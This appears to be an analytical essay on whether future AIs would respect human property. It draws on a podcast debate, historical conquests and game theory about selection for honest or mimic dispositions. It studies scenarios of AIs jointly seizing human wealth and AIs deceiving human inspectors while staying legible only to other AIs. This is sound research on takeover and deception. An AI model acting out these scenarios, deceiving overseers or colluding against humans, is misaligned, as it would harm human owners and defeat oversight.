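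If AIs own nothing, taking human property sets no precedent that could endanger property of their own. Assadi therefore proposes that AIs with lasting goals should have the right to earn wages and own land, shares and bonds. Companies would then have to build AIs that chose to hand over some of their pay, which would give the companies a commercial reason to work on AIs' values. Filan objected that people who could build such AIs could presumably also build AIs that did whatever people wanted, and would hardly need property law to protect them. Assadi replied that values would drift as people and AIs made and copied later generations, so humans might rely on AIs' good values at first and on property law afterwards. Instrumental lawfulness would then be the fallback once AIs' terminal lawfulness, or their affection for humans, had faded.

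### Agents that expect to fall behind

Filan's main objection was that property rights encourage useful work, and retired humans don't do any. AIs could take property only from owners who contribute nothing, so a working AI would have no reason to feel threatened.

Assadi imagines three tiers of AIs above the humans: A, the weakest, then B, then C. All three have jobs. As AI progress continues, the A-tier AIs will one day be as useless as the humans are now, though they will still own what they saved. If AIs have by then established that the strong may rob owners who do no work, the A-tier AIs will be robbed next. They can foresee this, and so can the B-tier AIs, who would be robbed later. Barnett has likewise argued that AIs would "get old" as better ones appeared, so they would not want a norm of robbing the old and weak.

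An obvious objection is that one AI's theft would barely affect such a norm, so each AI may as well steal before the others do. Barnett replies that the police can deal with a single AI that robs a single human. Taking everything from all humans, however, would require many AIs to agree, and agents that decide together have reason to consider the rule they are setting. This seems partly right, but AIs that can agree to take human property can also agree on whose property to spare next time.

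The tiers also depend on continuing progress. Filan thought AI designers might eventually run out of improvements, in which case the best AIs would never become obsolete. Assadi replied that changes in fashion and in how companies work could still put those AIs out of work, but this is weak support for a rule that has to last indefinitely. An AI might also be able to buy upgrades instead of retiring. Assadi asked why humans couldn't do the same, and Filan answered that engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, while human brains didn't evolve for that.

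Even AIs that will never be obsolete might have something to fear from robbing humans. Filan supposed that these strong AIs did 60% of the work, weaker AIs did 40% and humans did none. Assadi argued that if the strong AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay. Filan replied that the strong AIs could then rob the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas a human conqueror can't use captured land to copy himself. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could wreck their own data centres first, since a computer is much easier to destroy than a field. And if the economy always needs small, cheap models for repetitive work, the strong AIs would have to build new ones anyway. This gives strong AIs some reason not to rob humans, but only if the weaker AIs identify with humans enough to strike.

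The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AIs to working taxpayers who support the old. By Patel's estimate, an American with a six-figure salary pays about 20% of it to senior citizens. Few workers would choose to give that much to a 70-year-old stranger, but they pay because becoming an outlaw, or leaving a country where their business is doing well, would be worse. Patel says they might well leave if the tax were 99%, or if the law forbade them to work, and that humans should not put AIs in that position.

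Patel is right that people can support the old for decades without much affection for them. But the taxpayers who support them fear the tax authorities more than any precedent, and those authorities answer to voters, many of whom are pensioners or expect to be. A reader of Patel's post objected that groups which lose all their economic power seldom keep their political power, citing the European aristocracy. If that happened to humans, AIs would set the tax rate themselves. They might still want generous pensions for their own retirement, but they could limit those pensions to retired AIs.

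### Hens' eggs and a city owned by mice

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. If you saw a man collect eggs from a hen in his barn, you would not conclude that he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. Similarly, AIs might think no worse of an AI that took things from humans. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, also doubt that there would be many rival AIs in the first place.

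Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make every decision by running across a board with the options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. They can't say when or how this arrangement would end, but they are confident that the humans would come to hold nearly all the power, because the mice have no way to keep what they legally own.

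The story about eggs is a good test of the precedent effect because neighbours learn nothing about the man in the barn from his theft, since nearly everyone they trust takes eggs too. Suppose AIs believe that 60% of their fellows would never rob anyone, 30% would rob humans but never AIs, and 10% would rob anybody weak enough. An AI chosen at random then has a 10% chance of being a danger to weaker AIs. If it robs humans, it can't belong to the 60%, so the chance rises to 10/(30 + 10) = 25%, and its partners have good reason to be warier. But if AIs had believed that nobody was in the honest group, and that the other two groups were still in a ratio of three to one, they would have put the chance at 25% before the theft and had no reason to change it afterwards.

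Part of the precedent effect therefore depends on AIs believing that some other AIs are terminally lawful. In a world of only Ashes, an AI that robbed defenceless humans would only confirm what everyone had assumed. The robbery could still change what owners expect one another to respect, which is the part of the effect that Assadi stresses.

That danger depends on how the robbers justify taking the property. A rule that owners who do no work lose their property would threaten an A-tier AI, which could itself become obsolete. A rule that humans lose their property would threaten it much less, because it would still be an AI after it stopped working. Robbers looking for allies would have good reason to prefer the second rule, which wouldn't frighten the AIs whose help they need. That rule would also be easy to apply, since AIs could use a company's register of shareholders to cancel only the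 humans' shares.

American slavery is an uncomfortable precedent for denying one group's rights without making other people's property feel unsafe. From the 1700s until the 1860s, courts that reliably protected white people's land and contracts also enforced the ownership of black people. Whites did not infer that they might be the next to lose everything, because the law divided people by race. Unlike mice and hens, enslaved people were able to follow an argument and sign a contract, and they did a great deal of valuable work, but their enslavement did not cause a general loss of confidence in property.

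The line did put slave owners in danger. Assadi mentioned to Filan that after Nat Turner led a rebellion in Virginia in 1831, the state's legislators debated abolishing slavery because it was so dangerous. But the danger they feared came from the people they had enslaved, and they kept slavery anyway. If humans could not hurt AIs, the AIs would be even less cautious.

Assadi questions the idea of a line between humans and AIs. Most ways of dividing the world in two never lead to war, Assadi argues, and if fighting did break out, it might be between mixed coalitions of humans and AIs. Today's models also do not have a particularly alien culture. But Assadi thinks denying AIs rights would make the line natural, because they would then share a grievance against humans. In 1804, for example, after the Haitian revolution, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained in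 Haiti. The risk of such a grievance is a reasonable argument for treating AIs better, and uploads would blur the line further, since they would remember being human. However, a line can last without a grievance if one side benefits from it, as white slave owners did when they kept what they took from the people they enslaved.

Assadi thinks people don't trade with animals such as mice and hens because animals can't understand an offer. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if someone could explain the terms to them. Humans can understand offers. Amazon doesn't take an ice-cream seller's goods, even though the seller may have no idea how Amazon's corporate structure works. Filan replied that superhuman AIs might have forms of cooperation as far beyond humans as companies are beyond ants. Assadi thinks humans would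 still take part at whatever level they could understand, provided they and the AIs had started out in the same property system.

The ice-cream seller is good evidence that a gap in sophistication doesn't lead to robbery by itself. But the seller votes, and lives under police and courts that Amazon doesn't control. Cases like Filan's example of pigs show what the gap does without that protection. Pigs presumably don't want to die, and people kill them anyway because they like the taste. If agents reasoned as Assadi expects, people would worry that eating pigs set a bad example for the AIs that will one day be stronger than people. Assadi answered that pigs don't observe any rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about future AIs. Filan noted that people who work on AI risk have certainly thought about them, and most still aren't vegetarian. This observation is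 informal, but people who work on AI risk should be the most worried about setting a bad precedent.

### Cherokees and Tasmanians

Conquest gives a better idea of how powerful agents treat weaker ones they can talk to. Assadi thinks people exaggerate how often conquerors seize everything. After conquering Mexico, the Spanish made nobles of the Aztec royal family. The rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands until 1948, after the British Raj had ended. In a story Assadi told Filan, the Mongols planned to kill the people of China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, suggested taxing them instead.

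The conquerors in these cases showed restraint, but mostly towards people who were useful to them. The Spanish wanted local rulers because the population already obeyed them. Yelü Chucai's advice has the same logic as Thompson's argument for taxing miners lightly, and it would not have helped anyone who had nothing to tax except land.

The United States took far more from the Cherokees. Thomas Jefferson's policy was to persuade Native American tribes to switch from hunting to modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth as much land, and to acquire the rest through what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokees took up modern farming and set up a government similar to the American one. White settlers moved onto their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and sent the Cherokees to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point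 of view, because tribes further west learned that American promises were worthless and fought harder, so the wars cost more.

If Assadi is right about the western tribes, this is a real example of a precedent effect, but it was other Native Americans who lost confidence. There is little sign that white landowners began to doubt their own titles, and many of them gained from the removal. They apparently understood the removal as a rule about Native Americans, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to understand a rule about humans. The effect on the western tribes mattered to the United States because those tribes could still fight. Once AIs had robbed all humans, there would be no other humans left to learn from it.

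Jefferson's policy isn't much comfort either, because it would have left the tribes with about a tenth of their land. Assadi considers it economically rational, though not necessarily just. When Filan asked about partial seizures like this, Assadi said that humans who denied AIs all rights might eventually fight them and get less than they were due, as the Cherokees did. Filan also worried that even if each AI had only a 0.5% chance of starting a seizure, the first seizure could set off a chain reaction by giving the other AIs less reason to hold back. Assadi hoped that AIs would police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers, but Filan said it would have been hard for the United States to police Andrew Jackson.

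Tasmania is the case Assadi finds hardest to dismiss. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many of its technologies. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no authority to make a treaty with. They killed many of the Tasmanians in scattered fighting and moved most of the survivors to a penal colony, where the group dwindled. Assadi accepts that this may have been a total seizure that made sense for the Europeans, but sees two differences from the future of AI. The gap in technology was enormous from the start, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property.

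Assadi agreed with Filan that the gap between AIs and humans might eventually grow as wide. The argument therefore depends on the second difference, that AIs and humans would have lived for years under the same law. The Cherokees had treaties, farms and a government their neighbours could recognise, and they still lost their land. However, they were a separate nation on separate land, unlike someone who owns shares in a company alongside thousands of AIs. Assadi concludes that seizure is most likely if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs meets human society suddenly, and least likely if many kinds of AI gradually join mixed organisations.

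### Creatures too weak to resent us

In *Of Justice*, part of the same *Enquiry* that contains the sensible knave, Hume considers an even more unequal relationship. He imagines a species living among humans that can reason but is too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel its resentment, however badly we provoke it. Hume thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing except by our permission. In his view, rules of property exist because they are useful, and a rule against robbing such creatures would be of no use to us.

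In the terms of the seizure inequality, p, F, T and D are all zero. Only kindness is left to prevent seizure, and an AI may not have it unless somebody instils it. Hume thought animals were plainly in this position, and that Europeans had been tempted to imagine Native Americans were too. He also wrote that men, when united, had the strength to deny women all property, and in many nations did so, but that women were commonly able to break up this "confederacy" through their influence over individual men. Hanson hoped for something similar, that many ems would keep close ties with humans.

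Hume's passage raises what philosophers now call the Vulnerability Objection. If justice is a set of rules that self-interested agents keep for mutual benefit, it seems to offer nothing to people who can't contribute. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf replied in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) that it can include them, and later developed the idea in a book, *Strategic Justice*. Lina Eriksson's *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022) describes his model, in which agents meet repeatedly in pairs. In each meeting, one agent has a good to share, and the other is either active, and able to destroy the good if the offer is too small, or inactive and helpless. The roles change at random. An agent that offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty. From then on, others offer it nothing and reject whatever it offers them. An agent therefore loses by cheating even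 a helpless partner, because other agents punish it.

This gives third parties a reason to act, which Assadi's argument needs. AIs might follow a rule against robbing anyone who has never robbed others, and consider themselves free to rob any AI that breaks it. Each AI would then leave humans alone for fear of being robbed by the other AIs.

But there would be another rule available. The economist Robert Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, explains the problem with a simpler game, in which one worker at a time falls sick and the others may chip in to help. Suppose there are eleven workers, one of whom can never contribute. Chipping in costs 1 and is worth 3 to the sick worker. Workers who refuse to help somebody in good standing lose their own good standing until they next contribute, and the one who can't contribute always keeps it. When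 one of the ten able workers falls sick, the other nine give help worth 27. Each able worker falls sick one time in eleven and pays the other ten times, so the average gain per round is

(27 − 10)/11 ≈ 1.55

That is much better than having no scheme. Obeying is also in a worker's interest. A worker who refuses to help saves 1, but has a one in eleven chance of being the next to fall sick and would then lose 27, an expected loss of about 2.5 if the game is almost sure to continue. The rule that protects the helpless worker is therefore stable. But if the ten agree to leave that worker out, each has to help only nine times in eleven, and their average gain rises to (27 − 9)/11 ≈ 1.64. That rule is also stable, and all ten prefer it.

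Sugden concludes that the relationship between the able and the helpless is not mutually advantageous, even though a rule that includes both can last. Eriksson adds that the self-interested reason for sharing disappears once people can tell who will never contribute. In Vanderschraaf's game everyone is sometimes helpless, much as every AI in Assadi's tiers will one day be obsolete. Retired humans, however, would be easy to identify as people who will never contribute. A later article, *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, distinguishes the claim that a system based on mutual advantage can protect the vulnerable from the claim that it must, and Vanderschraaf's model establishes only the first.

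Sugden does see a way for the helpless to be included. People used to the rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute could easily take it to mean that everyone who can contribute should, and they might think it inhumane to leave someone out. AIs that developed under human law might extend its rules in the same way. That would be good for humans, but an AI that respected human property for this reason would no longer be calculating, and would have moved closer to terminal lawfulness.

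### Whether AIs could change the rule together

AIs would inherit a legal system that already covers humans, and while that system remained in force, any AI that broke the law alone might be punished. The AIs would have to act together to switch to a rule that excluded humans. Assadi points to two obstacles that bargaining theorists have found even among perfectly rational agents. Such agents can't always reveal what they know without giving away an advantage, or bind their future selves. An AI invited to rob humans would have to consider whether its partners planned to rob it during the switch.

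Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could overcome this by inspecting one another's minds, redesigning themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly building a third AI to represent them all. Humans could not join in, because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. Assadi is sceptical, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. Assadi grants that AIs will probably coordinate better than humans do, but thinks they will still have to judge one another partly by past behaviour.

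Inspection would weaken the precedent effect considerably if it worked. An AI that could read its partners' intentions would not have to guess from a theft whether they were dangerous. If it saw that they would rob humans but never AIs, it could join them without fear. But it could not inspect AIs that don't exist yet. The AIs that will be strong when an A-tier AI retires are among these, and its safety depends on how their builders design them. Today's AIs might be able to determine that too, if they control how their successors are made.

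The precedent effect is therefore strongest if the line between humans and AIs is blurred, if AIs expect to end up in the same position as the humans, and if they can't verify one another's intentions. All three seem more likely early on, while many kinds of AI work beside humans and still have trouble understanding one another. Later, the gap between humans and AIs will be wider, AIs will probably be better at inspecting one another, and progress may have slowed enough for the leading AIs to stop worrying about obsolescence. However, as the human share of wealth shrinks, AIs will have less to gain by robbing humans, which makes the precedent effect more likely to deter them if robbery still carries some risk.

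None of this applies to an AI powerful enough to do without all the others. Assadi acknowledges this and, in the post (last edited in January 2026), gives a 5–10% chance of the runaway software improvement that might produce such an AI. Anyone who thinks it more likely should expect less from the precedent effect. Assadi told Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement might be 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Those figures exclude lesser losses. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue in a world of humans and AIs, and some people to lose their property in them.

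## Selection when partners can tell who is lawful

The seizure inequality and the precedent effect both take an AI's goals as given and concern whether robbing humans would serve them. Competition also influences which goals AIs have in the first place, and it can favour AIs that are unwilling to steal. Suppose an owner needs someone to run a block of flats that no auditor will ever visit, and the candidates are Ash, a property manager that skims rents when nobody checks, and Birch, which never does. If hired, Ash could earn the same fee as Birch and steal as well. But an owner who can tell them apart will hire Birch, and Ash will get nothing. Birch would lose the contract too if it became willing to steal.

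Terminal lawfulness can therefore be profitable even though it means passing up some profits. How profitable it is depends on *observability*, the probability that an agent's partners can tell its real disposition.

### Gauthier's condition

David Gauthier, who reworked Hobbes's answer to the Foole, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compares two kinds of agent. Straightforward maximisers do whatever best serves their goals at each moment, including breaking agreements. Constrained maximisers keep agreements with others of their own kind even when breaking them would serve their goals better, but refuse to cooperate with anyone they recognise as a cheat.

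*Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons, 1994) sets out two conditions the argument needs. Everyone must be better off when all agents show restraint than when none do. Agents must also be "translucent", meaning each has a reasonably good chance of identifying what kind of decision-maker the other is. Constrained agents are then more likely than others to be taken for constrained, so they get more offers of cooperation.

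To see how good the chance has to be, suppose that agents meet in pairs. An agent that exploits a trusting partner gets 1, and the partner gets 0. Two agents that cooperate get 2/3 each, and two that don't get 1/3 each. Let r be the share of constrained agents in the population, and p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained agent falls for an unconstrained one when they meet. On average, a constrained agent gets

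1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

and an unconstrained agent gets

1/3 + 2rq/3

Both start from the 1/3 they would get without cooperating. A constrained agent gains a further 1/3 each time it cooperates with one of its own kind, and loses 1/3 each time a cheat takes it in. A cheat gains 2/3 each time it takes somebody in. Constraint pays if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq, which rearranges to

p/q > (r + 1)/r

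To turn this into a requirement for observability, suppose that a deal needs both sides' consent, that constrained agents consent only to partners they believe are constrained, and that they read any partner correctly with probability d. Then p is d², because both must read each other correctly, and q is 1 − d.

| Constrained share (r) | p/q must exceed | Observability needed (d) | Constrained agent's average if d = 0.8 | Cheat's average if d = 0.8 |
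|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 79% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Honest agents need to be better judges of character when they are rare, because they seldom meet anyone worth trusting and often meet cheats. When d is 0.8, honest and dishonest agents do equally well if about 45% of the population is honest. At that same level of observability, honesty spreads if the starting share is higher and dies out if it is lower. If this applies to AIs, the people who build the first generations have a lot of influence, because they choose the starting share.

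Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument may work only for a single agent joining a population of simple rule-followers who do not choose their dispositions rationally. This is a serious problem for Gauthier, who wanted to show that everyone has reason to be moral. The objection matters less for selection, which can make honest agents more common even if none of them chose to be honest.

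### Dispositions that an agent can't drop

Suppose another AI lends Birch computing time today, and Birch must return the same amount next month. Birch's honest disposition helps it get the loan but brings it no further benefit from the deal. If Birch could then drop the disposition, it would avoid returning the computing time. The lender can foresee this, so it needs to know that Birch's disposition will last, not only that Birch has it now.

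In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) uses this problem to ask what constrained maximisation consists of. It could be a permanent mechanism, such as a compulsion or a strong habit, that makes the agent cooperate whatever it wants at the time, or a new preference for dealing honestly with others who share that preference, strong enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. MacIntosh argues that neither reading gives Gauthier everything he wants, because an agent under a compulsion isn't choosing freely or rationally, and an agent with the new preference is doing what it likes best and so isn't constrained. MacIntosh favours the second reading.

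On that reading, an agent with purely instrumental reasons can make itself terminally lawful, at least towards its partners. The difference between the readings would matter for AIs that can edit themselves. Once the loan arrived, an AI with a compulsion to repay would be better off without it, so it would have reason to look for a way to remove the compulsion. An AI that preferred to repay would have no such reason, because without the preference it would do something it now dislikes.

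People can't edit themselves so easily, but the economist Robert Frank thinks that their emotions commit them to future actions. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that although a blush can be embarrassing when it gives away a lie, being known as a blusher can be a great advantage when others need to trust you. He models tastes as solutions to problems in which people do better if they can bind themselves to acts that will later seem unattractive. Someone who would feel terrible about stealing from an employer doesn't need to calculate whether the theft would be profitable, and an employer who can see this will trust them. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory amounts to a version of constrained maximisation and is therefore open to the same objections as Gauthier's.

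### Mimics

An agent that only looked trustworthy would do better than either Ash or Birch, because it would get the contract and then steal the rent. Selection should therefore favour convincing fakes, and whether they can take over depends on what produces the signal. If one gene or component caused blushing and another caused honesty, an agent could easily have the first without the second. But if guilt causes both, an agent can't lose the honesty without also losing the blush.

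Experiments suggest that people aren't very good at telling who will cooperate. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports laboratory data on people who could choose whom to play with. Those who intended to defect were chosen as partners more often than those who intended to cooperate, unless the rules made it likely that people would play with cooperators. Gauthier's and Frank's arguments require the reverse. The result suggests that q in Gauthier's condition is high compared with p, though strangers in a laboratory have much less to go on than colleagues or neighbours do.

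One remedy is to demand a signal that a cheat would find too expensive. The Czech research group LEVYNA ran three experiments with more than 2,200 participants to test when such signals reveal a person's intentions. Under time pressure, expensive signals separated cooperators from selfish people more clearly but did not consistently predict who would cooperate afterwards. When participants had longer to think, cooperators tended to choose cheap signals, and these predicted later cooperation more reliably.

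Even perfect tests would not eliminate mimics if testing reduced an agent's payoff. Suppose a check always reveals the truth but lowers the checker's payoff in Gauthier's game by 0.05. An honest agent that skips the check loses 1/3 each time it meets a mimic, so checking raises its average payoff only when more than 15% of partners are mimics. When mimics are rarer than that, honest agents stop checking, and the mimics multiply until they exceed 15% again.

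### Preferences that change what other people do

Gauthier's model has only two kinds of agent. Economists have studied a much wider range of preferences with the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari helped to start in 1992. In these models, agents act on their preferences, and their actions determine their material payoffs, such as food, money or offspring. The preferences of agents with higher payoffs become more common. An agent can therefore value something other than its own payoff, and the model shows whether agents like it would spread or disappear.

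Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example that could involve two people fishing in the same lake. If one puts in effort x and the other effort y, the first gets a payoff of

(10 − y/2)x − x²

so each person's fishing leaves less for the other. Two people who care only about their own payoffs both choose an effort of 4 and get 16 each. Now suppose that one of them is spiteful, and subtracts half of the other's payoff when deciding what to do. If each knows what the other wants, the spiteful one fishes harder, at about 4.52, and the selfish one cuts back to about 3.87. The spiteful one gets 16.02 and the selfish one only 14.98. A rare spiteful person would therefore do slightly better than the selfish majority, who mostly meet one another and get 16.

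Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, explain why this happens. A disposition affects an agent's payoff directly, through what the agent does, and indirectly, through how others respond. If an agent is already doing what is best for itself, a slight bias in its behaviour hardly reduces its payoff directly, but others' response to the bias can raise its payoff by much more. In a companion paper, they show that some degree of almost any such bias benefits the agent in almost every game, if others can observe it. Economists such as Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman had argued that competition drives out firms that don't maximise profits. These results imply that competition can fail to do so when rivals know what a firm wants and react to it.

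This is good news for terminal lawfulness, because competition need not favour agents that care only about their own gains. But the same reasoning applies to spite. If owners could see that an AI loved ruining anyone who resisted it, they might pay it to leave them alone, and it would prosper for the same reason that Birch does. When others can see an agent's preferences, the agent benefits from preferences that lead them to act in ways that help it, and honesty is only one of these. Spite also lowers gains once it is common, since two spiteful people get only 14.81 each from the lake.

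*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) gives the most general results on how much observability is needed. Agents in its model are matched at random to play a two-person game, and the paper considers cases where they always, sometimes or never see each other's preferences.

When agents always see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that it gives the pair the highest payoffs available to them. In Gauthier's game, that outcome is mutual cooperation. If agents never see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which neither agent could get a higher payoff by changing only its own action. The equilibrium in Gauthier's game is mutual cheating. These results also hold when observability is almost perfect or almost absent, except that any chance of seeing each other's preferences,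 however small, may destabilize an inefficient equilibrium that would be stable without observability.

The stag hunt, another standard game, shows how this could happen. A hunter can catch a hare alone, or two hunters can catch a stag that is worth more to each of them. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If everyone hunts hares, nobody gains by switching alone. But suppose that in one meeting out of a hundred, each hunter can tell the other's type with certainty, and both know this. A new type of hunter could hunt stags when it recognizes its own type in such a meeting, and hunt hares the rest of the time. It would never do worse than the others and would occasionally do better, so it could spread.

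A signal's reliability matters more than how often players receive it. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that when a signal reveals almost nothing about the other player's preferences, all the strict equilibria remain stable, however often players receive it. In a stag hunt, a player who acted on such a vague signal would usually hunt the stag alone. For AIs, this means that occasional reliable inspections could encourage honesty more than constant but superficial monitoring.

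Efficiency here, though, counts only the two players' payoffs. Suppose two AIs can each earn 3 by leaving a retired human alone, or 5 by robbing the human together. The human would lose 10, so the robbery destroys wealth overall. But the human isn't a player, so robbery is the efficient outcome for the pair. If the AIs could read each other perfectly, selection would favour the preferences that let them rob the human.

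### When like meets like

Agents may not need to see each other's preferences if they tend to meet others like themselves. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) study populations where preferences are hidden but matching is not completely random. They measure how far matching departs from random with an *index of assortativity*, σ. When a new type is very rare, σ is approximately the chance that one of its members meets another. It is 0 if agents meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own kind. Among people, σ tends to be above 0 because they often deal with relatives, neighbours, and others who share their religion or culture.

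Alger and Weibull find that selection favours a type they call *homo moralis*. If π(x, y) is the payoff from doing x when the other agent does y, this type tries to maximise

(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

The first part is the agent's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if the other agent acted as it does, a version of Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only as they could want everyone to act. The weight κ is the agent's degree of morality. Alger and Weibull's main result is that the evolutionarily stable κ equals σ.

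In Gauthier's game, *homo moralis* values cooperating with a cooperative partner at 2/3 whatever κ is, and values cheating that partner at (1 − κ) · 1 + κ · 1/3, or 1 − 2κ/3. It therefore prefers to cooperate if κ is more than 1/2. Honesty can be stable even when agents can't tell who is honest, provided they meet their own kind more than half the time, because a rare cheat would then mostly meet other cheats.

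AIs that can be copied might often meet copies of themselves. A firm might use copies of one AI for its sales, accounts and legal work, and they would deal with one another all day. By Alger and Weibull's reasoning, selection would favour a high degree of morality among these copies. But if an AI with this sort of morality considered robbing humans, it would ask how AIs would fare if they all did it. The formula counts only the payoffs of the agents that meet, which would not include retired humans, so the AI's answer would depend on the precedent effect.

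Agents can also choose whom to deal with, rather than being matched by chance. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, model a large population in which any two agents may leave their current partners if both would prefer to be together. Purely selfish agents can lose out because they get stuck in inefficient arrangements. Agents that care only about a pair's total payoff can also lose out, because they may accept a tiny share of it. For every fixed compromise between these two aims, there is some game in which agents with those preferences fall behind.

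Wang and Wu identify two types that succeed when agents can see each other's preferences. One cares first about the pair's total payoff and then about its own share. If it gets a bad deal, it can find another agent of its type and split the proceeds evenly. The other, which they call "parochial efficient", gets nothing it values from dealing with other types, and tries to maximize the pair's total payoff when it deals with its own.

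When agents can't see each other's preferences, only the parochial type keeps its advantage. An agent of the first type that leaves a bad partner risks ending up with a cheat. A parochial agent risks less, because it places no value on its existing deals with outsiders and so gives up nothing by looking for its own type. As parochial agents leave, they sort into groups of their own type and cooperate efficiently within them.

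Partner choice reliably produces cooperation, but the agents that keep their advantage when motives are hidden place no value on anyone outside the group. This is probably the most worrying result in this literature for human owners. Parochial agents wouldn't necessarily rob outsiders, since the model is about whom agents work with. Wang and Wu also mention some evidence in the other direction, a recent model by Avataneo in which agents are matched at random and selection favours treating everyone alike when agents are unlikely to meet the same partner repeatedly.

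### Copies, inspectors and track records

Partners could have much more evidence about whether an AI is lawful than about whether a person is. A human job applicant brings a few references, whereas an AI could bring the record of every other copy of the same mind. If a mind steals at one in every thousand unguarded opportunities, it has only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 of them without stealing. A thousand copies could face that many opportunities in a morning, while a human employee might need a whole career.

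Copying would also reduce the cost of thorough inspection. If inspecting one mind is informative about a thousand copies, the cost per deal in the earlier example falls from 0.05 to 0.00005, and checking is worthwhile when as few as 0.015% of partners are mimics, instead of 15%. An unmodified copy also keeps the disposition that the inspectors saw, which helps solve MacIntosh's problem of agents that drop their honesty after receiving a loan.

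However, a track record shows only how an agent handled the kinds of opportunity it has had to break the law. Ash had ten perfect years because an auditor was watching. A million copies of Ash would have had ten million perfect years, and all of them would have started skimming when the auditor closed. A record is useful evidence about unguarded opportunities only if some past opportunities were unguarded and someone still found out what the agent did.

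Inspection has a different weakness, because how well an agent can be read depends on who is reading it. Suppose that capable AIs can read both AIs and humans correctly 99% of the time, while humans can read AIs correctly only 60% of the time. Between AIs, p is about 0.98 and q is 0.01, so a constrained agent does better than an unconstrained one once about 1% of the population is constrained. When an AI deals with a human, p is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, and the chance q that the human falls for a cheat is 0.4, so p/q is only about 1.5. Constraint can be the better strategy only if p/q is greater than 2, so here it would do worse however many agents were honest. If an AI could tell which sort of partner it had, selection would favour keeping its word to AIs and cheating humans.

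An AI might even design itself so that other AIs can decipher parts of its mind that humans can't. An AI inspecting it would see that it kept its promises to anyone able to read those parts, while to a human its mind would look mostly honest and a little obscure in places, as any complicated mind would. Honest AIs have an incentive to make themselves easy to understand, but dishonest ones have at least as strong an incentive to seem easy to understand.

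Humans could hire AIs to read other AIs for them, much as shareholders who can't follow a company's accounts rely on auditors. That should help, especially if the hired AIs compete and get paid for exposing one another's mistakes. But owners would then need some reason to think the hired AIs were honest with humans, and they couldn't check this by reading those AIs themselves.

### Partners with nothing to offer

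A partner that screens for honesty wants to know whether the other side will be honest with it. Koons makes the related point that Gauthier's argument from translucency shows that being trustworthy in mutually beneficial exchanges can be rational, but doesn't yet show that being just is rational. For Gauthier, being just also means giving others a fair share of the benefits.

The gap is wider for someone with nothing to exchange. Gauthier requires bargainers not to better themselves by making others worse off than they would have been without any interaction, but only if they intend to cooperate. If working with a human is worth 2 to an AI and robbing the human is worth 3, the AI does better without an agreement, and Gauthier's argument gives it no reason to seek one. As the value of the human's work falls towards zero, even a tiny gain from robbery is enough to make robbery the better option.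 Constrained maximisers would treat such people much as Hume expected us to treat creatures too weak to resist us, but without the kindness he thought would restrain us.

Agents in Gauthier's theory bargain knowing exactly who they are, so the theory doesn't show that the AI should keep an agreement it would have made if it hadn't known whether it would be an AI or a human. A self-interested agent also has no obvious reason to honour this imaginary agreement over all the others. For example, most people would agree to wear a paper hat every Tuesday for ten million dollars, but that gives them no reason to wear one when nobody has offered them the money.

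Gauthier also expects people who cooperate to become fond of one another, as players in an orchestra might. This seems true of many people, and constantly calculating whether a partner's wishes matter may be more trouble than caring about them. But this fondness depends on human psychology, and AIs may not share the relevant traits. It would also work best between colleagues, and a retired shareholder may never have spoken to the AIs that run the company.

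Selection might produce a third kind of property manager, Cedar. It values keeping its word to partners for its own sake, and would do so even if it could cheat them safely, but it has no objection to robbing anyone else. Cedar is terminally lawful only toward its partners, and other AIs find it just as trustworthy as Birch. Suppose that it earns a little extra from defenceless owners, and that this lets its copies multiply 1% faster than Birch's each round of copying. If there is one Cedar for every 999 Birches at the start, there will be equal numbers after about 700 rounds. Neither inspection nor a perfect track record with partners would slow this down, because neither would reveal anything the partners wanted to avoid.

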